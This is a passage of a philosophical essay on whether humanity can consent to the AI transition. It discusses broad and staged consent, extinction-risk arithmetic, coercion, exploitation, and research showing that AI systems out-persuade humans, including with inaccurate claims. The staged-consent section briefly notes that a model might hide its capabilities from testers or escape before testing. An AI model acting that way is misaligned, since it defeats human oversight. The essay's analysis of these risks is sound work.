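Scale is the most obvious difference between a drug trial and the AI transition, but it matters to consent mainly because an experiment on eight billion people will, in practice, include some who didn't volunteer. If everyone had freely volunteered, the experiment might still be reckless, but nobody could complain that they hadn't been asked.

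A more important problem is that people can't opt out of the AI transition. The six men at Northwick Park couldn't leave the experiment once the antibody was in their blood, but each of them could have declined to take part. Idris, the fisherman, faces the risks of the transition even though he has never used a chatbot.

The two cases also differ in whether people can learn from a disaster. A drug can kill a volunteer just as irreversibly as an AI system can, but other people survive to change the rules, which nobody could do if a superintelligence killed everyone. After the Northwick Park trial, in which the men had received their doses only minutes apart, an expert group recommended that researchers give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next.

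### Broad consent

In medical research, people can also agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. UK Biobank holds samples and health information from half a million volunteers, who agreed when they joined to health research in general. Under this kind of agreement, called broad consent, researchers describe the limits on their work rather than each study. These limits include the purpose of the research, the body that must approve it and the right to withdraw.

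O'Neill discusses a related arrangement for genetic data, in which the public first approves the system for collecting and using the data, and each person then gives a more limited consent to particular uses of her own. The company deCODE used such a process for a project in Iceland, although critics objected to how the organisers conducted the public stage. O'Neill thinks individuals must also have simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens. She writes that without trustworthy institutions, requests to choose between incomprehensible options "may be ethically bogus and legitimate nothing".

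Broad consent would suit some uses of AI. A hospital could ask patients whether researchers may use their scans to train diagnostic software, even if nobody yet knows which diseases it will detect. The patients don't know what the researchers will do, but they have a fair idea of the worst that could happen, which is a loss of privacy and perhaps trouble with an insurer.

"AI research for the benefit of humanity" sets no such limit. It resembles a biobank form that lets scientists do to the donor, or to anyone else, whatever they later think useful. Even an ordinary genetic test can affect someone who never agreed to it. In O'Neill's example, a woman discovers a genetic trait that she shares with her identical twin, who may have chosen not to know. A better form can't make one twin's consent cover the other, and a company that builds superintelligence would need consent that covers billions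 of other people.

### Agreeing to become someone else

Even if the transition goes as well as the companies hope, people might be unable to know beforehand what they are choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she could learn in no other way and also change what she values. Her most famous example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it and tell you that it's wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it would be like for you until you become one.

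Paul's everyday example is having a first child. A woman without children can't fully imagine what it will be like to love her own child, and becoming a mother may change her so much that her present preferences are a poor guide to what she will want. Paul concludes that the woman can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each life and comparing how good it would be for her.

Losing the need to work might be similar. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy briefly turns from extinction to the risk of losing meaning, which he names after *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. A 45-year-old nurse whose life centres on her patients can read forecasts of higher incomes and endless holidays, but she doesn't know what it would be like if nobody sick ever needed her again. After ten years without work, she might be happy and think her old devotion a little sad.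 It isn't obvious that her later contentment should count for more than her present dread.

Paul's puzzle is about rational choice, however, and someone can validly consent to something whose value she can't estimate. A doctor doesn't wrong a childless woman by giving her the fertility treatment she asked for. The woman knows that she doesn't know what motherhood is like, and she can decide against it. The nurse is just as aware of what she doesn't know, but she can't keep the old society by refusing the new one.

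Another reply is that people can rely on testimony. Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that someone can learn from others that she would be glad to have had a child, even if she can't imagine what it will be like. Testimony is less useful for judging a society that nobody has lived in. Yampolskiy suggests looking at retired people, who have an income without a job and can spend their days socialising or fishing. Their testimony is useful, but they live in a society that other people keep running, and many have decades of work to look back on.

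Paul suggests that people can choose an experience to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Aaronson gives a similar reason in *Should GPT exist?*, where he says that curiosity and wonder are central to why he wants systems like GPT to exist. He doesn't know whether AI can help humanity out of its other crises, but he wants to see what happens when people try. That may be a good reason for him to take a chance with his own future. But other people aren't making a mistake if they would rather not find out, and he can't satisfy his curiosity about a transformed society without changing the one they live in.

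### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In the same essay, published in February 2023, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger. He later pointed out that it was the risk he would accept, though his estimate of the danger was about the same.

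Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. He points out that even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, a 2% chance amounts to 160 million. He doesn't treat such calculations as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, and philosophers still disagree about when to trust the result.

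His more practical warning is about repetition. If 2% is acceptable for one model, the company may think it acceptable for the next, and its competitors may think the same about theirs. Häggström says that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. For 35 independent releases, the chance of surviving them all is

0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49,

or about 49%. To keep the combined risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

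The releases would probably not be independent, because their danger may depend largely on something they share, such as whether current training methods can give a model reliable goals. If so, surviving the early releases would be some evidence that the later ones are safe, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models will also be more capable, so a good record with weaker models may be a poor guide to their safety.

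Whatever the exact total, someone who accepts Aaronson's bargain once hasn't accepted it 35 times. Aaronson imagined a single 2% risk in return for the answers to all the great questions, whereas a typical release offers a somewhat better model. A company that asked for consent to each release separately would also leave out the combined risk of the releases it planned and those it expected from its rivals. People would need to know that more than anything else, so the company would have to disclose it.

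### Asking again at each stage

Since people learn more as a technology develops, perhaps they should consent in stages. Drug developers usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, with a chance to stop after each trial. Similarly, the public could approve one generation of AI systems, see what happened, and then decide about the next. It could also reserve the right to withdraw its consent, and attach conditions, such as requiring independent testers to show first that a system can't copy itself onto other computers.

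This would work well for harms that appear gradually and that people can undo. If an AI tutor makes children worse at reading, a school can notice within a year and go back to books. Withdrawal becomes harder as people grow dependent on a system, and some will object to losing it. By February 2023, a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and Aaronson was already asking what right anyone had to take generative AI away after people had tried it.

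Conditions help only if somebody can check them. Häggström doubts that the companies' current safety tests are good enough for this. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in the leading models for months after their release. A sufficiently clever model might hide what it can do, a problem that drug trials don't have. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe. Yampolskiy has the same worry, and warns that a system might already have escaped by the time anyone tests it.

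Even in a biobank, withdrawal isn't always complete. A participant in UK Biobank can forbid any further use of her samples but can't remove her data from completed studies. An AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recover copies that others have downloaded. Withdrawing consent would also have no effect on a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

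Staged consent therefore protects people only while they can still stop. If they can't tell which stage is their last chance to stop, any stage that could be requires as much information and as strong a right to refuse as consent to the whole transition would. Requiring less because a stage is "only the next model" would defeat the purpose of the stages.

Yampolskiy would stop well before that point. He wants to ban general superintelligence permanently and instead build narrow systems that each do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold. People could consent to most of these tools in the ordinary way, because the makers can say what each tool is for and test whether it works. The makers would still have to disclose that someone might use a protein model to design a poison.

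## Does consent count when one side holds most of the power?

A person can understand a risk and still accept it only because someone more powerful is asking. Suppose an AI company wants to open a laboratory next to Marta's farm and have its software run experiments with dangerous chemicals in the laboratory. The company tells her everything it knows about the danger, she understands it, and she signs a form accepting the risk. Philosophers have described at least four ways the company's power might still spoil the agreement: coercion, a lack of acceptable alternatives, exploitation and domination. Some of these can void her consent, while others leave it valid but make the agreement unfair.

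### Threats and offers

If the company owns the valley's water supply and says it will cut Marta off unless she signs, that is coercion, and her signature gives it no permission. If it offers to dig her a new well in return for signing, she can turn it down and carry on as before. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, roughly what would have happened without it. A threat leaves her worse off than the baseline if she refuses, whereas an offer leaves her better off than the baseline if she accepts.

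It is less clear how to set the baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that in a street robbery the baseline could be that the victim expects to keep her money, wants to keep it, or has a right to keep it. These usually coincide, but they differ in Nozick's example of a slave whose master beats him every day. One morning the master says he will skip the beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, but compared with what the master owes the slave it is a threat. Philosophers call a baseline "moralised" if it depends on what people owe each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists several accounts that use one. On such a baseline, if a company already lets fumes drift over Marta's fields, its proposal to stop in return for her signature is a threat, because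 it owes her clean air anyway.

In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) thinks a threat invalidates consent when it is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision, because the coercer is then making a choice that belongs to the victim. A robber whose only threat is "Your money or I mock you!" acts illegitimately, but the threat is too weak to invalidate consent. A threat can also be strong but legitimate. If a woman tells her idle boyfriend that she will leave him unless he pays rent, and he pays, the money is hers, even if he would rather have had a broken nose than lose her.

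### No acceptable alternative

Now suppose nobody has threatened Marta, but a drought has ruined her harvest and the company's payment is the only way she can keep the farm. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of acceptable options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and sleep but little else, so he isn't in charge of his life.

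Raz was describing what a whole life needs, and a single agreement can be valid even when someone has no better option. A patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die can still consent to it. Marta can probably consent too, and she would be worse off if the law forbade the company to pay her. But the company can't rely on her consent if it caused her desperation, for example by pumping the valley dry. AI developers are in a similar position when they ask people to accept the transition because a society without advanced AI is no longer available, since the developers are removing that option.

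A lack of alternatives can already undermine consent to automated decisions, such as those about bail, loans and school places. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what entitles anyone to use such systems to make decisions about other people. They consider consent first and find that it often fails. People may not know that a system is assessing them, many could not follow an explanation of how it works, and they often have no reasonable way to avoid it. A defendant whose court uses risk-scoring software can't move his case to one that doesn't. A borrower can't avoid algorithms by switching lenders if every lender uses them. A school with human admissions staff may be too far away for a child to attend.

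Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent is weakest for people who are poor or socially marginalised, because they have the fewest alternatives. If a local school uses an algorithm, a wealthy family's application to it may be voluntary, because the family could move closer to a school that doesn't use one, but a poor family's application is not. A system could therefore have valid consent from most of its users but not from those whom a bad decision would hurt most. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can at best legitimise low-risk systems.

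Requiring reasonable alternatives for valid consent looks too strict in the case of a patient who must take a drug or die. But no doctor decided that only one drug would work, whereas a court or school chose to make access to something people need depend on an algorithm, so it has more to answer for.

Workers face a milder version of the problem. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) examines consent to the risks of nanomaterials, which workers are among the first to handle. It identifies three features of a relationship that affect consent: how dependent one side is on the other, how close they are personally, and whether they share interests. These affect how much opportunity a person has to reflect before agreeing. An employer could give Rosa, the insurance clerk, a month to think about a new system and a colleague to discuss it with. That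 would help if she had another job to go to, but Spruit and colleagues argue that reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives.

### Unfair bargains

Suppose the company would have paid a farmer with savings $40,000 to accept the laboratory, but pays Marta $2,000 because it knows her harvest was ruined. She is still better off than if the company had never come. Alan Wertheimer called this mutually advantageous exploitation. He judged whether such a price was fair by comparing it with what the parties would agree to in a competitive market, where neither could take special advantage of the other's misfortune.

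Wertheimer holds that exploited people can give valid consent. Marta knows what she is accepting and prefers it to her other options, so the company may open the laboratory, but it owes her a better price. If her consent were treated as void, she would have to return the $2,000, which would only make her poorer. A whole society could also give valid consent to unfair terms. If a translator's income rises by 5% during the AI transition while the owners of the systems become a hundred times richer, she may have agreed to the transition and still have been treated unfairly.

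This applies only if the stronger side was free to walk away. A lifeguard who demands a drowning swimmer's house before throwing a rope is selling help he already owes, so the swimmer's agreement is coerced as well as unfair.

### Power that nobody uses

Finally, suppose the company owns Marta's water but has never threatened to cut it off. The manager is friendly and mends her pumps for free. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the company still dominates her, because it could interfere in her life whenever it liked. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may live comfortably for years but has to keep the master in a good mood.

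Domination doesn't void every agreement. If the manager asks to borrow Marta's ladder and she says yes, he may take it. When he asks her to accept a danger to her life, her yes is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because she can't be sure what would happen to her if she refused. If she has good reason to fear losing her water, her consent is probably invalid even though nobody has mentioned the water.

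Even free consent leaves the domination in place. If Marta happily signs over permanent control of her water, the company can still ruin her the following year. Pettit argued that power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest it, and that consenting to it once isn't enough. If one AI company alone controlled a superintelligence, everyone would depend on its goodwill, even if the public had enthusiastically agreed and the company cured diseases and never harmed anyone.

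The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith has applied the standard of non-domination to research on solar geoengineering. A small experiment leaves nobody at the researchers' mercy, but research is how a government or company would gain the ability to change everyone's climate, and the time to ask who will control that ability is before it exists. The standard doesn't rule out all such research. A project that publishes its results and answers to the countries it might affect doesn't give anyone the kind of power over them that a secret national programme could.

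### When someone else applies the pressure

Sometimes the person who asks for consent isn't the one applying the pressure. In one of Millum's cases, a man threatens to beat up a woman unless she gives a stranger $500. The stranger takes the money without knowing about the threat and puts it in his mattress. When she escapes and asks for it back, he should return it. Millum concludes that the threat made her consent invalid even though the stranger did nothing wrong.

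But in another case, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to the tattooist, who can't stop the man, and asks him to go ahead because she would much prefer the tattoo to the beating. It seems permissible for the tattooist to tattoo her. Millum thinks her consent is still invalid, but that the tattooist may act on it because this is a reasonable joint decision, one they would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

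The test can allow people to share a cost. If the woman has to sell her bicycle for $100 to avoid a beating, she would rather keep it and be given the money. But the buyer needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford to give $100 away, so the sale is reasonable for both of them. A rich buyer who could easily lend her the money should not take the bicycle.

In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) starts with a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened him. The man wouldn't pay if there were no threat, yet the bodyguard has clearly earned his fee. Enoch's explanation is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The man agrees to pay rather than go unprotected. He doesn't agree to pay rather than be safe for free, but the bodyguard doesn't owe him free safety. The person who made the threat does, and so would have no right to keep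 the money if the man paid him instead.

But the bodyguard is no longer entitled to the fee if he is working with the attacker. Enoch also mentions a borderline case in which the bodyguard isn't part of the plot but makes little effort to end the threats because they are good for business. Gerver (2021) similarly argues in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that consent under a third party's pressure can be valid if the person asking for it has offered every option he has a duty to offer.

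AI companies often say that if they don't build superintelligence, a less careful rival will. Someone who accepts this might support the more careful company as a bodyguard. If the company had no part in creating the danger and could not reduce it any other way, her support might authorise it to protect her. But each company in a race adds to the pressure that the others cite as a reason to race. It may also have other ways to reduce the danger, such as helping to negotiate a treaty under which everyone slows down. A company that ignores those options while it profits from public fear of its rivals is like a bodyguard who doesn't want the threats to end. It can't treat people's preference for it over a worse company as permission to race.

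### Paying a country to say yes

Suppose Idris, the fisherman, lives in a poor country that faces a 5% chance of destruction by AI whatever its government does. A group of AI companies offers to raise the country's national income by 10% if the government publicly endorses the transition. The government accepts, and the companies announce that the country has consented to the risk.

To see why this doesn't follow, let *v* be the value of surviving at the country's present income, let *w* be the value of surviving with 10% more, and count destruction as zero. The government compares

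refusing: 0.95 × *v*

accepting: 0.95 × *w*

Since *w* is larger than *v*, it should accept. But it should also accept if the risk is 50% or 99%, because the same risk appears on both lines. The companies therefore learn from its answer only that it prefers more money to less.

To find out whether the country accepts the risk, the companies would have to offer it a choice between the extra income with the risk and its present income without it. The country should accept only if 0.95 × *w* is greater than *v*, which means life with the extra income would have to be at least 5.3% better than life without it. A country where many children go hungry might think the extra income would improve life that much, and a richer country might not, but neither has been offered the choice.

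In Enoch's terms, the government consented to endangerment with money rather than endangerment without it. Which comparison matters depends on what the country is entitled to demand from the party seeking its consent. It is entitled to demand that the companies not endanger it, so they would need its consent to being endangered rather than safe. If the money came from a charity that had nothing to do with AI, the country might owe the charity the endorsement it had promised. But the charity could not give the companies permission to endanger the country, because it never received that permission itself.

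The country could have refused on principle, as a defender of the companies might point out, but it would have given up a tenth more income without making anyone safer. Refusing could make people safer if enough countries did it together to stop the project. Suppose the companies make the same offer to 100 governments, and the project will end if 60 of them refuse. Any government that expects most of the others to sign has a reason to sign too, since its refusal alone won't stop the project. All 100 might therefore endorse the transition even if every one of them would have preferred that they all refuse.

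The companies have not bought what they claim to have bought. This does not mean that they coerced anyone by offering money, or that the government has to return it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Companies might instead offer people a share of the wealth that AI will create later. People who accept have to trust the company to pay at a time when they may have much less power to force it to.

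Earlier bargains have failed in this way. In 1868, after a war that had gone badly for its army, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. Under the treaty, any later transfer of the land required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult Sioux men. Prospectors then found gold there, and the Sioux came to depend on government food. In 1876, Congress voted to end their rations unless they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land the following year. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

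Ordinary people can make governments and companies keep their promises partly because these institutions depend on them. Workers can strike, customers can leave, and governments rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and security forces used machines instead of people, these forms of pressure would weaken. People might still be able to vote, but a ruler who no longer needed their labour or obedience would have less reason to respect the result.

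The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century because they faced the threat of revolution and couldn't credibly promise to share wealth later. They could have broken such a promise once the unrest had passed. Extending the vote gave poorer people power that would outlast the unrest. By the same reasoning, people asked to accept the AI transition should prefer lasting control to a promise of income.

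Suppose a company promises Idris $10,000 a year from 2045, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone will be able to make it pay. If it will pay only when someone can force it to, the promise is worth an average of $3,000 a year to him. If the company already intends to break its word, it has deceived him and his consent is void. If it is sincere and he knows the promise may be unenforceable, he can validly accept the gamble. Breaking the promise later would still wrong him, but by then withdrawing his consent may achieve nothing.

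The company could reduce this problem by paying in advance or giving people voting shares now. Even shares depend on a court that can force the company to respect them. People who think human labour will remain valuable, or that courts will remain strong, have less reason to worry. But a company that expects to replace most workers can't reassure them by pointing to the bargaining power they have today.

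### Wants shaped by what is available

Power can also affect what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have fitted to their options. After ten years on a company's allowance, a former nurse might say she never cared about having a vote on how the company is run.

Not every such preference is suspect. A climber who loses a leg and takes up chess has adapted sensibly, and nobody should doubt his consent to a chess tournament. On Enoch's account, which he set out in a 2020 paper and recalls in his later one, a choice lacks one of the values of autonomy, which he calls non-alienation, if injustice played the right kind of part in causing the preference behind it. Injustice played no part in the climber's love of chess, but it might have in the nurse's indifference to voting,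 if the company had unlawfully shut people like her out of its decisions until she stopped wanting to take part.

This differs from coercion. The man who hires a bodyguard always preferred paying to getting hurt, and the threat only made that preference relevant. The nurse, however, used to want a say and no longer does. Spruit and colleagues cite Carolyn McLeod and Susan Sherwin, who argue that belonging to an oppressed group can reduce people's trust in themselves, which makes it harder for them to choose autonomously. Such a person may agree without feeling any pressure.

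The obvious objection is that discounting people's preferences is paternalistic. If people in a poor country say they want AI companies to build there, and a philosopher in a rich country replies that poverty has distorted their wishes, he insults them. Injustice has shaped nearly everyone's preferences to some degree, so the powerful could use the same reasoning to ignore anyone. They could also dismiss refusals, for instance by claiming that a community rejects AI only because years of bad schooling have made it afraid of technology.

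The objection is right that an unjust history doesn't give anyone else the authority to choose for the nurse. If she wants to spend her allowance on fishing trips, she should be free to. But it isn't paternalist to tell the company that it can't treat her indifference as permission when the company's own injustice produced that indifference. That limits the company's power over her without limiting her choices. The cases are harder when ignoring a person's consent leaves them worse off, as it would if Marta lost her $2,000. There it seems better to remove the injustice and ask again than to declare that she doesn't know what she wants.

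### When the company owns the persuader

A company may also change people's minds more directly, by talking to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes emotional manipulation from its definition of coercion, since a manipulator need not threaten anyone. He might exploit guilt or loneliness, or hide facts that would lead someone to refuse. Manipulation can still invalidate consent, at least when it deceives people about what they are agreeing to. Honest persuasion cannot invalidate consent, because giving people reasons is a large part of informing them.

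AI systems are already very good persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their attitude to an issue after a written conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from world championships. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

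In the first two studies, the AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control group. The elite debaters did 6 points worse than the AI. After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they were still about 4 points behind. In the third study, 19 canvassers, who typically had around 10,000 career conversations behind them, were 5.9 points less persuasive than the AI.

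The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could provide. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, each person had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

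Some of the information was inaccurate, and people had trouble telling. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A company that sought consent through its own chatbot could therefore mislead people without their noticing, even if nobody at the company intended to.

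Five to ten months later, among people who answered again, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. This is reassuring about people's lasting beliefs but less so about consent, because a person needs to sign a form or cast a vote only once. A company could time its campaign for the week before a referendum, and the result would stand after voters had returned to their earlier opinions.

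The experiments can't show how large such an effect would be. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for about 14 minutes, and most voters would probably not spend that long discussing policy with a company's software. A shift of several points on an attitude scale also isn't the same as a shift in votes. The company's opponents, such as a small charity or a group of fishermen, could also afford to use the same systems to argue against it.

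That would work only if the systems would argue for both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence may flow to the companies that supply persuasive AI, even if everyone has equal access to it, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer that asks the public to accept superintelligence wants a particular answer, and it may also control the AI that people consult before they give it.

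People would have good reason to distrust that adviser even if it passed every technical test. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses software to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Customers may reasonably distrust the software even if it is certified, because the insurer profits from overestimating their risk. A developer could address this distrust by leaving the explanation to people who would gain nothing from consent, and by giving its critics equally capable systems. It could also ask for consent again several months after its campaign ended, when most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would have worn off.

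## Is it enough that people would have agreed?

A developer could avoid the difficulties of informing and persuading people by arguing, without asking them, that they would agree to the AI transition if they understood it and were under no pressure. This appeal to hypothetical consent has respectable precedents in two of the best-known theories in modern moral and political philosophy, which use imagined agreements.

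### Two imagined agreements

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". A person behind the veil doesn't know whether she is rich, gifted or devout, or which generation she belongs to, so she can't pick principles that favour her. Rawls argued that people in this position would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off did as well as possible.

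Rawls expected them to choose cautiously, by taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. It would be absurd as a general guide to life, since it would stop anyone from crossing a street to buy bread. Rawls thought it made sense only when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, she cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes.

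The AI transition plausibly meets two of these conditions. Estimates of the extinction risk run from Aaronson's 2% to Yampolskiy's 99%, and few outcomes could be less tolerable than extinction. But whether people care about gaining more depends on their circumstances. A healthy man with a good pension may not need a richer world, but a woman dying of cancer needs a cure. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, thought that people who don't know which position they will occupy should treat each as equally likely and choose whatever is best on average. His chooser would accept a dangerous gamble for a large enough prize, while Rawls's might refuse it. So nobody can say what people would agree to behind the veil without first deciding how those people treat risk, which is much of what people disagree about with AI.

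T. M. Scanlon's test, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), doesn't use a veil of ignorance. Under it, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object to a principle because of what it would mean for someone in her position, and we compare the strongest individual objection to it with the strongest individual objection to the alternatives. Many people's small objections don't add up to outweigh one person's grave objection. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where the equipment is giving him painful shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must do so at once, however many millions are watching.

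If superintelligence promised only better entertainment, Idris, the fisherman, would be in much the same position as Jones. He could reasonably reject a principle that let a company risk his life to amuse other people. But the life of the woman with cancer is also at stake, and she might reject a principle that forbade the company to try. Idris can answer that the company would be putting him in danger, whereas nobody gave her the disease. Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters, and about whether to weigh his complaint by his prospects beforehand or by what actually happens to him.

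Scanlon's test concerns the reasons people have to reject a principle. Its result doesn't depend on how anyone would vote or what anyone has actually said. If someone rejects a principle unreasonably, that rejection doesn't count against it.

### Dworkin's objection

In a 1973 essay on Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't demand the painting for $100 in court on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

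Dworkin allowed that an imagined agreement can be a way of making an argument. If poker players find mid-hand that a card is missing, one of them may say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand. The player with the best cards never agreed to this, so he breaks no promise by objecting. The player who wants to abandon the hand is really arguing that doing so is fair.

Rawls could accept most of this, since he used the veil to work out which principles are fair and didn't claim that anybody had promised to follow them. The objection is more damaging to a company that claims the public has, in effect, consented. Before they heard that AI might cause extinction, many people would probably have welcomed a machine that could cure diseases. A company that relied on that earlier enthusiasm would be like the buyer who demands the painting at Monday's price.

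### What Enoch tries to save

David Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter despite Dworkin's objection. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would surely have agreed to it. Enoch considers two reasons to doubt that this matters. The first is Dworkin's point applied to consent, which is a power and so has no effect until someone uses it. Similarly, a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal.

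The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, fears death, and cares about her family and her projects. But these already seem reason enough to give her the blood. If the doctor's permission depends on what she would have agreed to, and that depends on her reasons, then his permission depends on her reasons, and we don't need her hypothetical consent to explain it. Wong raised a similar doubt about geoengineering.

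To show that something has gone wrong here, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from blood. Neither has said anything, but one is a Christian Scientist who, in his example, is committed on religious grounds to refusing it. Georgette Malette would have been in this position if she had left her card at home. Enoch is sure there is some moral difference between the two cases, but not that it is large enough to make the transfusion permissible in one and wrong in the other. The natural way to describe the difference is that only one of the patients would have agreed.

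He also answers the claim that consent is redundant. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, the first patient might have agreed out of fear, out of duty to her children, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in any of these cases, then what matters is that she would have agreed, not her particular reason.

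This answer works better for some imagined conditions than for others. When we ask what the patient would say if she were conscious, we leave her values as they are. But asking what a citizen would accept if he were rational may only be another way of asking what he has good reason to accept. Similarly, an enthusiast who claims that any rational person would agree to superintelligence has claimed that there are good reasons for it, and he still has to give them.

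Enoch ends by distinguishing two values that consent can protect, non-alienation and sovereignty. A person has non-alienation when her life fits her deepest commitments, and sovereignty, roughly, when she has the final say over what is hers to decide. A doctor who gives blood to the first patient and withholds it from the Christian Scientist respects what each cares about, so hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation. But it can't serve sovereignty, because neither patient has decided anything. By the same reasoning, a benevolent company might build a future that suits everyone's deepest values and still take the decision away from them.

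### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund's version of hypothetical consent, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), would apply even to people who refuse. He imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Estlund argues that because Joe would be wrong to refuse, his refusal would have no force, and he would be under her authority as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. Consent given under threat is commonly thought to be void, and perhaps a refusal can also be void when it is morally wrong.

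On this view, the army officer who ordered people out of the valley at gunpoint might have had some authority after all, while the flood threatened. Enoch thinks Estlund's version is especially vulnerable to the objection that consent is redundant. Whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the passengers' injuries and the attendant's training, seems to be a reason for him to help her even if nobody imagines him agreeing.

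A developer might use Estlund's argument to claim that, because people are dying of diseases superintelligence could cure, healthy people are wrong to refuse and their refusals don't count. But Joe risks little by carrying stretchers, and it is hard to see why Idris would be wrong to refuse a serious risk to his own life and his children's. Even a wrongful refusal often still counts when it concerns the person's own body. If a man is the only match for his dying brother and refuses to donate bone marrow because of an old quarrel about money, he may be acting disgracefully, but the doctors still can't take the marrow without his consent.

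Estlund also wanted to explain when people have a duty to obey. A duty to follow someone organising a rescue is different from permission for others to endanger you. That duty also doesn't obviously extend to whichever company reaches the scene first.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the risk of human extinction since the early 2000s, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people would have reason to take the gamble. He rejects the comparison between AI development and Russian roulette, which Yampolskiy has used, and instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several months. Surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and ageing will kill most of us within decades. A superintelligence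 might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is an improvement if

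(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or, rearranged,

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. Bostrom also lets life after the launch be better as well as longer. If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is, the threshold becomes

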